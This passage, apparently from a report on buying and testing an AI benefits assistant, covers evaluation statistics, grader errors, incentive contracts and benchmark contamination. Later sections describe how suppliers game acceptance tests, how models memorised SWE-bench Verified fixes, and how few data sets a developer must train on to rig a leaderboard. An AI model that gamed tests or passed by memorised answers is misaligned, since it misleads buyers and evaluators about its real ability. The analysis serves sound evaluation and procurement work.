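Repeating a question is also a poor substitute for asking a new one, but it does measure how much a model's answers vary, which a single run can't. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that are easily confused when a test reports a single score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed list of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those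 in the test. The agency mostly cares about generalized accuracy, because future claimants will ask questions that aren't on its list.

The difference affects how certain a result is. If the list is all that matters, the only uncertainty comes from the model's varying answers, and enough repeats will remove it. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty that no number of repeats can remove. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

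*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

*B* is the variation between questions, some of which are harder than others, and *W* is the variation between runs of the same question. Running each question more times shrinks only the second term.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, such a model treats the log-odds of a right answer as the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who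 chose between two such AI models on their benchmark scores might be paying for a difference that would disappear with new questions.

Whether to add questions or repeat them depends on where the variation comes from, as two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show. A set of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions, but answers to the same question varied less than on the logic problems. More questions would therefore make the table average more precise, while the logic average would gain more from repeating each question.

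The mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they rest on more assumptions. For a contract, the agency may prefer a larger sample and a calculation that the supplier can check by hand. The mixed models could still help the agency prepare the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty of a question had little to do with the difficulty its writers had assigned, and such a mismatch can be a sign of a faulty question.

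### Consistency as a requirement

Two assistants with the same average score can treat claimants very differently. Suppose one always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 20 wrong, while another has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly. If the agency asks each question five times, the first assistant is right all five times on 80 questions and the second on about 33.

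*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from Princeton researchers, points out that a buyer can plan around a fixed set of failures but not around unpredictable ones. The agency could send the 20 difficult kinds of question to caseworkers, but it could not do this with the second assistant because it would not know which questions to send.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind that submission, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service problems from τ-bench, where an agent changes airline bookings and issues refunds. For each task the researchers calculated (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of successful runs, and averaged the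 results. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, as do five failures, while four successes give 0.36. Because a system can be consistently wrong, a buyer has to read this score alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. Their overall reliability score also covers whether a system copes with changed conditions and whether its stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months, that score improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated software faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely.

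The study used only two benchmarks and one software setup for each, and several newer models have come out since. Still, it gives buyers reason not to assume that a more accurate model is also steadier. According to the Princeton submission, 90 percent accuracy may be enough for a system that helps staff but too low for one that acts alone.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) found a similar gap on much easier questions. It tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 percent right. When a model had to be right on every try and every variant in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. On average, each failed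 at least once in about 19 families. Every family had at least one success in four tries, so the models could do the tasks, but not every time.

These figures don't measure how often the models fail on everyday questions. Each family started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test is harder than ordinary use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the previous six months. The most useful detail for the benefits agency may be that 73 percent of wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text. If claimants can send photographs of their payslips, the agency should test those separately and more than once.

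The agency requires three correct answers to each question. The 299-case and 628-case calculations still work if each question counts once and an "error" means at least one serious error in the three answers, but the supplier's risk can be much higher. If a system with a 0.2 percent error rate makes its errors at random, about 0.6 percent of questions will have at least one, and its chance of passing the 628-case test falls from 87 to 27 percent. If it always makes errors on the same questions, its chance stays at 87 percent. Both sides should run a small pilot to find out which pattern is closer to the system's behaviour before they agree on the number of errors allowed.

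### Graders that make mistakes

When the agency is looking for errors in fewer than 1 percent of cases, even a grader that is right 99 percent of the time can make the test unreliable. Suppose the good system makes serious errors in 0.2 percent of cases and the grader also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of sound answers. The chance of a clean run over 299 cases drops from 55 to 12 percent. Missed errors hurt the buyer. If the grader misses half of all serious errors, a clean run shows only that the true rate is below 2 percent.

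How well a model grader marks depends on the material. Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, reports an average kappa of 0.628 between its model grader and two people on 16 tasks, close to the 0.642 between the two people. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which examines reports on humanitarian emergencies, one model grader reached 0.762 on items from professionals' reports but only 0.470 on items from machine-written ones. An agency that checked its grader on caseworkers' letters could therefore misjudge how well the grader marks an assistant's answers.

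Graders can also be lenient on one kind of test and accurate on another. For *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of AI-built web applications, engineers re-marked 300 results. On tests of single functions, the automatic grader's average of 0.770 almost matched the engineers' 0.775. On tests of how parts work together, the grader again averaged 0.770, but the engineers averaged 0.720. A difference of 0.05 could decide whether a supplier close to the pass mark wins a contract.

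The answer key may also be wrong, and such mistakes are more common among the questions that systems fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures in which each question has ten human answers. No more than three of the ten people had given the official answer on 13 percent of all questions, compared with 53 percent of the questions that every tested model failed.

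This is a good reason to let the supplier challenge failures. But if the agency rechecks only failures, every correction will favour the supplier, so it should also have people re-mark a random sample of passes. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, likewise advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

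### Cases that do not represent real use

A larger sample makes a result more precise, but it does not make the questions more like those claimants ask. Suppose an assistant gets 99 percent of questions right when the claimant's hours are regular and 80 percent when they vary. If one test question in ten concerns varying hours, the assistant will score about 97 percent. If four claimants in ten have varying hours, only about 91 percent of real answers will be right, and adding a thousand test questions in the old proportions will still give a score of about 97 percent.

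The agency can draw its test cases at random from recent enquiries, or test each type of enquiry separately and weight the results by how common that type is. Both methods depend on the agency's records, and people who telephone about their benefits may ask different things from those who will type into a chat window at night. The agency should therefore compare the mix of enquiries with its records again once the assistant is in use.

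### Severe errors and small groups

An average can also hide serious errors, as in Song's example of a system that gained overall accuracy while doing worse on a compliance rule. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit. The violations they found most often on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. The benefits agency could likewise set one pass mark for overall quality and another for serious mistakes about money, such as at most two errors in 628 cases.

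Sampling becomes impractical for the rarest and worst failures. An agency with 100,000 conversations a year might still see close to 1,000 serious errors from a system that keeps just under the 1 percent limit. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one case in 10,000, the agency would need 29,956 test cases with no failures. Directly testing the software that enforces permissions is more practical for a failure such as disclosing another claimant's payments.

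Small groups need their own samples. If 3 percent of claimants have a disabled child, a random sample of 628 will contain about 19 of them. If the system answers all 19 without a serious error, the agency can conclude only that the serious error rate for those families is below about 15 percent. The agency could add cases until it has 59, enough to show a rate below 5 percent if none has a serious error, or 299 if it wants the same protection for these families as for everyone else. When it calculates the overall score, it should weight the group's cases to match the group's real share of claimants.

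Each additional pass mark gives a good system another chance to fail. If an agency runs the 628-case test for each of five groups, a system with an error rate of 0.2 percent in every group would pass all five only about half the time. With 1,049 cases per group and five errors allowed in each, it would pass about 90 percent of the time, but the agency would have to mark 5,245 cases. Most agencies can't afford that, so they will have to reserve the strictest limits for the groups that a wrong answer would hurt most and accept wider uncertainty for the others. They will also have to tell bidders before the test which limits apply to which groups.

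## How payment for test scores shapes what suppliers do

How often the benefits assistant misleads claimants depends partly on how hard the supplier works on it. The supplier can have an expert check every page of the rule store or only a few, and it can write instructions for awkward cases or leave them out. The agency sees little of this work but does see the test score, so it is tempted to pay for that.

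Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the agency, pays someone else to do work that it can't fully observe. The agent, here the supplier, decides how to do it. ("Agent" here doesn't mean an AI agent.) The agency doesn't know how hard the supplier worked, because test results also depend on luck. Economists call this moral hazard, or hidden action. The agency also doesn't know how good an assistant anyone could build for the money, though the supplier usually has a better idea.

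A supplier that cares only about this year's profit has no reason to do more than the minimum for a flat fee. Paying for the test score gives it a reason, but it will then work on whatever raises the score, whether or not that helps claimants.

### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed sum even where good measures of performance exist. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills that standard exams cover. Some teachers even cheated. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

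In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal sees noisy measures of some of them. If the principal can measure only the first of two tasks, the best rate of pay for it is:

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the principal of a little more work on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which the agent's cost of doing more of each task rises with work on that task, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which it rises with work on the other task. *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measure.

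The numerator lowers the rate when the unmeasured task is valuable and competes for the same people. If the two tasks support each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the rate goes up. For instance, cleaning up the rule store would improve the assistant's answers inside and outside the test. The denominator lowers the rate when the measure is noisy and the supplier dislikes risk, which is another reason to use a large test.

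Under some conditions the best bonus rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who could offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure lateness but not care or courtesy, and a job done without care is worthless. The builder divides a single supply of effort among all parts of the job and is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Given any bonus for speed, the builder would shift all effort away from care, so a flat fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

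Commercial construction contracts often do include such bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial building being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. The benefits agency can likewise tie more of the payment to the test score if its caseworkers regularly check what the test leaves out. It can also restrict what the supplier does, since Holmstrom and Milgrom found that constraints can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure. Or it can divide the work, paying one supplier by test score to look up limits and deadlines and another a fixed fee to advise on complicated households.

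*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that base pay on something other than what the principal wants. Such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the agent is indifferent to risk, and how far short depends on how the measure relates to the goal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. A larger test reduces the risk, because luck matters less, but does not change the distortion.

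Some measures lose much less of their usefulness than others when suppliers are paid for scoring well on them, so Goodhart's law is too sweeping as a guide for buyers. This saying holds that once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) connects it to studies of managers' pay, teaching to the test, performance pay for doctors and police statistics.

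### A small model of gaming

Suppose the supplier can put effort *e* into improving the assistant's quality and effort *h* into gaming the test. Each unit of *e* adds one point to the score and each unit of *h* adds *g* points, so *g* measures how easy the test is to game. The agency values only the assistant's quality.

- Score: *e* + *gh*
- Value to the agency: *e*
- Cost to the supplier: (*e*² + *h*²)/2

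The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The agency pays *w* per point, plus or minus a fixed sum that determines how the two sides share the gains. The supplier therefore chooses *e* and *h* to maximise *w*(*e* + *gh*) − (*e*² + *h*²)/2. It increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives *e* = *w* and *h* = *wg*.

The joint surplus is the agency's value minus the supplier's cost, since the payment only transfers money between them. Substituting the supplier's choices gives a surplus of *w* − *w*²(1 + *g*²)/2. This is largest when 1 − *w*(1 + *g*²) = 0, so the best rate is *w* = 1/(1 + *g*²), which gives a surplus of 1/(2(1 + *g*²)).

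| Ease of gaming, *g* | Best rate, *w* | Quality, *e* | Gaming, *h* | Score | Surplus | Surplus if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

The easier gaming is, the less payment should depend on the score. If an agency ignores gaming and pays the full rate of 1, then with *g* = 2 it gets a score of 5, but the supplier spends 1.5 more on effort than the resulting quality is worth. Even at the best rates, the score is 1 in every row while quality falls from 1 to 0.2, so an agency that looked only at scores would think the three assistants were equally good.

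The table also shows roughly how much a test that is harder to game is worth. If one unit stands for $1 million, lowering *g* from 2 to 1 raises the surplus by $150,000, so the agency could reasonably spend up to that much on a better test. In practice the agency won't know *g*, but it can look for signs of gaming, such as a score that climbs from one version to the next while caseworkers' ratings of real conversations stay flat.

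In this model the best rate is never zero, because gaming takes no time away from quality. If the same engineers do both, the supplier's cost gains a term *ceh*, where *c* lies between 0 and 1, and its effort on quality becomes *w*(1 − *cg*)/(1 − *c*²). With *c* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, this effort is zero at any rate of pay, so the agency pays only for gaming. A supplier that would have delivered some quality for a flat fee might even deliver less when paid by score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder does.

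### When a pass mark is the best way to pay

Buyers who use acceptance tests usually pay all or nothing. Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, worked out when that is the best choice for a buyer of machine learning. In their model, a client such as a hospital pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients to admit or treat at home. The provider privately decides how many labelled examples to pay for. The client tests the classifier on random cases and pays on a schedule announced in advance. The client wants the most accurate classifier it can get within a fixed budget.

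If the provider can choose only between careful and cheap work, the best schedule pays the whole bonus for any score that careful work makes at least as likely as cheap work does, and nothing otherwise. Saig and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about the best way to decide between two explanations of the same data. The client is in effect testing the hypothesis that the provider cut corners. The better the test separates the two explanations, the smaller the bonus can be:

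Smallest bonus = extra cost of careful work / (chance of passing after careful work − chance of passing after cheap work)

The benefits agency can apply this to its own tests. Suppose careful work costs the supplier $80,000 more than cheap work and results in serious errors in 0.2 percent of cases instead of 1 percent.

| Test | Careful work passes | Cheap work passes | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
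| 299 cases, no errors allowed | 55% | 5% | $160,000 |
| 299 cases, 1 error allowed | 88% | 20% | $118,000 |
| 628 cases, 2 errors allowed | 87% | 5% | $98,000 |
| 628 cases, 3 errors allowed | 96% | 13% | $96,000 |

A $100,000 bonus would be enough with a 628-case test that allows two errors, but not with the stricter 299-case test, which careful work fails too often.

A stricter pass mark than the one that needs the smallest bonus can protect claimants better. With 628 cases, the mark that needs the smallest bonus allows three errors, because the Neyman–Pearson rule gives equal weight to failing a good system and passing a bad one. An agency that worries more about passing bad systems would allow two errors and offer a bonus $2,000 larger. Its average payment would be about $85,000 instead of $92,000, because a careful supplier would earn the bonus less often.

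When suppliers can choose among more than two levels of effort, a single pass mark is still best if a higher score always makes it more likely that the supplier worked harder and if extra work brings diminishing returns. Saig and colleagues checked how often a pass mark is best using a public database of learning curves, which record how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. A pass mark was the cheapest schedule in more than 85 percent of cases, and restricting the client to all-or-nothing schedules generally raised the budget it needed by less than 1 percent.

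In a further test, clients had to estimate the learning curve from a small pilot. When a client underestimated the achievable accuracy, it lost some accuracy, and the loss grew gradually with the size of the error. When it overestimated even slightly, accuracy collapsed, because the provider's most profitable response was to give up on the bonus and use the smallest possible data set. A buyer that is unsure how good a system can be should therefore set the bonus mark on the low side. But a low mark makes it harder to keep bad systems out, so the buyer may want separate marks for acceptance and for the bonus.

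### Where the work stops

An all-or-nothing payment rewards improvement only near the pass mark. Suppose the 628-case test allows two errors and carries a $98,000 bonus, and the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year. Halving the rate of serious errors from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would spare about 100 claimants a year. It would also raise the supplier's chance of passing from 87 to 97 percent, adding about $10,000 to its expected bonus. Halving the rate again, to 0.05 percent, would spare another 50 claimants a year but add only about $2,000.

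Suppliers far below the pass mark have little reason to improve either. An assistant with a 2 percent error rate has almost no chance of passing, and cutting the error rate to 1.5 percent would raise that chance to only about 0.4 percent. Claimants would face 500 fewer serious errors a year, but the supplier would earn almost nothing for the improvement.

Paying a fixed amount per point of test accuracy avoids both problems. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) models this arrangement with a buyer that wants high accuracy and low payments. The supplier gathers *n* examples at a fixed cost each, and the expected accuracy is 1 − *θ* − *d*/*n*^*p*, where *θ* is the error that no amount of data can remove, *d* reflects the model's complexity, and *p* determines how quickly error falls as data is added.

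This simple scheme gives the buyer at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of what it could get if it could see the supplier's work and knew what was achievable. The guarantee rises to about 70 percent if error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If examples are cheap enough, the buyer does not need to know *θ*.

The guarantee holds even if the buyer has only one test case, because the supplier in the model cares only about its average profit, not how much that profit varies. A small firm whose income for the year depended on a single test case would care about the risk, and would either ask for more money or decline the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula accounts for this by lowering the rate as noise and the supplier's dislike of risk increase.

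Ananthakrishnan and colleagues seem to contradict Saig and colleagues, who found that payment by the point was not the best schedule. The results differ mostly because the buyers want different things. Saig and colleagues' buyer gains nothing from leftover money, like a department that must spend its budget by the end of the year, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' buyer keeps what it doesn't spend. Payment by the point also requires less knowledge of the supplier's costs, which suits an agency that knows little about them.

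An agency that doesn't know what score is achievable is worse off under any payment scheme. If 99 percent accuracy is easy to reach, the supplier can profit by pretending that the task is hard and stopping at 95 percent. To prevent this, the agency has to leave the supplier some extra profit when the task is easy and ask for less work than would be ideal when it is hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the buyer's losses grow with the range of possible difficulty. If the agency instead sets one target score for all cases, a supplier with an easy task stops when it reaches that score. The baseline score of a freely available model narrows the range of possible difficulty and strengthens the agency's bargaining position.

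Both models cover suppliers that do too little work, but not gaming of the test. In both, the buyer draws test cases at random from real use and the supplier can't see them in advance, so the supplier can raise its expected score only by building a better classifier. This is the case where *g* is zero in the small model. The payment advice based on them therefore depends on the agency keeping its questions fresh and secret.

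### Benchmarks that many suppliers chase

Public benchmarks influence developers even without a contract, because high scores attract customers and investors. The organisation that publishes a benchmark is then in a position like the buyer's, because the weight it gives each question affects how much a developer gains when its system answers correctly.

Haupt and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to choose those weights. A benchmark designer announces them, and a developer that dislikes risk decides where to invest. For a single question the best weight is:

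*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*)

This time *w* is the question's value to society, *x* is how much the developer's investment improves the result, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. If *w* and *x* are both 1, the question's weight is 0.8 when *rs* is 0.25 and 0.5 when *rs* is 1. When there are many questions, the formula becomes *v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*, where the matrix *M* records which questions improve together and Σ records their noise.

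The researchers estimated proxies for the three ingredients using questions from OLMES, a collection of standard language-model benchmarks. Their proxy for value drew on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over or help with. Few questions matched work that people wanted AI to do or help with. Every mathematics question scored worse on this measure than at least one general-knowledge question.

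Haupt and colleagues estimated improvability using a family of models trained with different amounts of data. For about half of the questions, the cheapest way to improve was fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For 14 percent, it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, at a median cost of $250,000. A benchmark that counts all questions equally therefore encourages developers to focus on the half that fine-tuning can improve cheaply. The researchers estimated noise by repeatedly training one small model. HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most likely continuation of a passage, was about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, even after they adjusted for difficulty.

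These estimates come from AI models far smaller than the leading ones. The survey also covers only workers, leaving out customers, students and others, so another choice of values would rank the questions differently. A greater concern for buyers is the model's assumption that society benefits from the score itself, which counts a point gained by gaming as much as a real improvement. A question that developers can easily raise scores on by memorising the answer would look highly improvable and could be given extra weight.

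Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model rivalry between developers. Each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many comparisons with its rivals as it can. In the model, developers that turn money into abilities in similar ways can end up with similar models. Developers with different strengths may specialise, though a shared leaderboard can draw even very different firms towards the same mix of abilities. If extra investment brings diminishing returns and the developers that are behind still have room to improve, the gaps at the top close over time.

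Raman and colleagues compared this with ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The ratings covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. A developer's new top model tended to improve most where the developer had been furthest behind. An extra gap of 10 rating points went with 4.8 points more improvement. A check on raw votes suggested that chance errors in the ratings, which can create a pattern like this, explained only a small part of it. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent. Some developers still kept their particular strengths.

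The data do not show that leaderboards caused any of this, since developers also copy one another's methods and respond to paying customers. Because the top scores are close together, a buyer can infer little from a difference of a few ranks, and a lower-ranked model may suit the buyer's task better.

Direct evidence of gaming is also scarcer than the theory might suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores with their ability on other benchmarks. If developers trained for the published benchmarks or reported selectively, their models should look better on them, but the difference was not statistically significant. That doesn't rule out gaming, because the comparison tests for a general advantage across many models and could miss one supplier that games one test. It also defines possible targets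 loosely, as any benchmark on which a leading developer has reported a score even once. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote for models, and a developer manipulates the outcome by training on some of the tasks.

One recommendation from contest theory conflicts with the small model. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, study contests in which people can raise their results through creative work, which depends on ability and which the organiser values, or through routine work that anyone can do. When AI makes routine work easy enough, everyone relies on it and the results no longer separate able contestants from weak ones. They recommend giving the top performers a larger share of the reward, because creative work takes substantial effort that small prizes don't motivate.

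In the small model, by contrast, higher pay increases gaming and quality in the same proportion. Which advice is better depends on whether suppliers soon run out of easy ways to game the test, because extra pay goes mainly into quality only once they do. Qiu and colleagues support their account with nearly 1,500 programs from contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. They used a language model to count the creative and routine techniques in the programs. More skilled contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques than the others but a similar number of routine ones. Those contests predate ChatGPT, so they show what happens when routine work still takes a fair amount of effort.

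### Repeat business and reputation

A supplier that hopes for a renewal risks losing future profits as well as this year's bonus. Suppose gaming the acceptance test would save it $60,000, while four more years of the contract would bring it $30,000 in profit each. If the agency finds out with probability *q* and then ends the contract, gaming costs the supplier *q* × $120,000 on average, which exceeds the savings when *q* is above one half. The agency can raise *q* by having caseworkers review real conversations, and it can increase the supplier's potential loss by sharing its findings with other agencies that might buy from the same supplier.

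The agency can also reward things it can't define well enough for a contract. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies firms that combine a formal measure with a manager's judgement. The judgement can correct for distortions in the measure, but no court can enforce a payment based on it, so the employee has to trust the firm to pay what it promised. The firm will pay only if its relationship with the employee is worth more than the money it would save by not paying.

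A better formal measure of performance can help or hurt. Baker and colleagues show that if the measure is nearly perfect, the firm can manage well enough without the employee's trust, so the employee can't rely on its promises to reward work based on judgement. In other cases, a better measure makes the relationship more valuable and leaves more room for judgement. A supplier has the same worry when an agency promises to consider "overall helpfulness" at renewal, and would want evidence that the agency had kept such promises before.

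Prendergast's (1999) survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature* reports the prediction that explicit performance contracts will be rare in complex jobs, where people have many ways to shift their effort. Advising claimants is a complex job, which is a reason for a modest bonus and a serious review before renewal. But the threat of non-renewal is weak if switching suppliers would be too costly for the agency, and it has no force in the final year of a contract that can't be extended.

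A supplier can also learn what the buyer needs from repeated payments, a process that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues model over *T* rounds. The buyer's total loss, compared with having the best available classifier free of charge from the start, grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average loss per round falls as *T* increases. But in the scheme they use to prove this, the buyer pays for the early rounds and then keeps using the classifiers it already has. An agency that rents its assistant can't do that, because it loses access when it stops paying.

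### One general model, many buyers

Most of this theory concerns a supplier that works for one client. The developer of a large language model has thousands of customers and will not retrain the model because one benefits agency offers a bonus. The agency's payment can influence only what its own supplier controls, mainly the rule store, the instructions, the filters and the choice of model. If the remaining errors come from the model itself, a larger bonus mostly makes the supplier's income riskier.

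Buyers would gain from offering a bonus together, but each would prefer that the others offer it, because improvements to a general model benefit every customer, including those that paid nothing extra. As a result, they offer too little in total. Joint purchasing of the kind Royall recommends would make the bonus large enough for a developer to notice. It would also make gaming the shared test more profitable, since a supplier that did so once could win many contracts.

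Other customers also affect what the agency gets through the work they reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that rewarding a supplier for one task makes it harder to get effort on every competing task. If coding leaderboards bring a developer most of its new business, its best engineers will work on coding, and plain explanations of benefit rules will get whatever effort is left. The agency can't see or change those rewards.

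The learning curve is also much harder to estimate than it is for Saig and colleagues' client, who can train small classifiers and project how accuracy will grow with more data. A benefits agency can't run such an experiment on a leading language model, and the supplier may not be able to either. A new release from the developer can also lift the assistant past a target score that would otherwise have taken months of work to reach, and the supplier then earns the bonus for switching models. Claimants are no worse off, but the agency has paid for work the supplier didn't do. The agency can avoid this by updating its baseline with the newest available model shortly before signing, and paying only for what the supplier adds.

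## How suppliers raise scores without improving the system

Before an acceptance test, a supplier can raise its score by improving the assistant, or in ways that make no difference to claimants. The benefits agency sees a higher score in both cases. If the supplier corrects its rule store, the assistant will also do better on questions that aren't on the test, such as next month's enquiries, but it won't if it has only learned the test questions. The supplier may not know which has happened, because much of the inflation in published scores starts by accident.

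### Training on the test

Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a system's training data or in anything it can look up. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, lists three sources: web pages that quote benchmark questions, artificial training examples built from benchmark problems, and public data sets that include the test portion. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people also copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other data sets soon after release. If the agency publishes sample questions to help bidders, next year's models may be trained on them. A supplier can also contaminate its assistant without training it, by adding the samples and their answers to the searchable rule store.

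Training on benefit rules and past enquiries is legitimate, and the agency should want it. But if the training material includes the test cases, the test cannot distinguish memorised answers from competent ones. An assistant that gets 85 percent of unfamiliar questions right and has memorised the answers to 30 percent of the test will score 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 85 = 89.5 percent.

The effect of contamination on a real score is hard to measure because there is no identical clean model for comparison. To get around this, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, invented 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was right. For each of two models, Singh trained one version on the answers to half of the tasks and another version on the answers to the other half. On tasks whose answers were not in their training, the versions scored about 25 percent, the rate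 expected from guessing. Training on the answers added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Because the tasks were artificial and the training fairly light, a buyer can't subtract these figures from a real score to correct for contamination.

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model has to fix a reported problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI helped popularise the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers had checked the tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

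OpenAI gave two reasons. First, it had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Many of the hidden tests rejected sound fixes, for instance by requiring a function name missing from the instructions. Second, models had memorised material about the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a required setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

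The two faults made each other worse, because when a test checks for something the instructions leave out, an assistant may be able to pass only by having memorised the solution. This doesn't show that any developer cheated, since the projects' code is public and developers have good reasons to train on it. But a buyer comparing two coding assistants on this benchmark would still have been partly comparing how much each had memorised.

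### How much of a benchmark a cheat has to train on

Many benchmarks combine dozens of data sets into one ranking, and a developer that cheats on purpose does not need to train on all of them to put its model first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates the smallest number that would be enough.

When the ranking uses a plain average, a developer can catch the leader by training on the questions from only some of the data sets, starting with those where its model has the most room to improve. The total gain it needs is the gap to the leader times the number of data sets. Suppose a benchmark has 57 subjects and the model's average is 10 points below the leader's, so it needs 570 points in total. If it scores 40 percent in its weakest subjects and training raises each of those to 100, it gains 60 points per subject and needs only ten subjects to catch up.

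The researchers did this calculation for all 22 models on the leaderboard for MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and all 4,507 on the BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard. The table gives the result for the median model.

| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of data sets against each rival | 29 | 12 |
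| Average share of rivals matched or beaten | 44.5 | 22 |

The last rule is the hardest to rig because beating a rival by 40 points counts for no more than beating it by one, so a few perfect scores help little. But a model's position can change when other models join or leave the list, which is partly why the 2025 edition of HELM, a widely used test suite, uses average scores.

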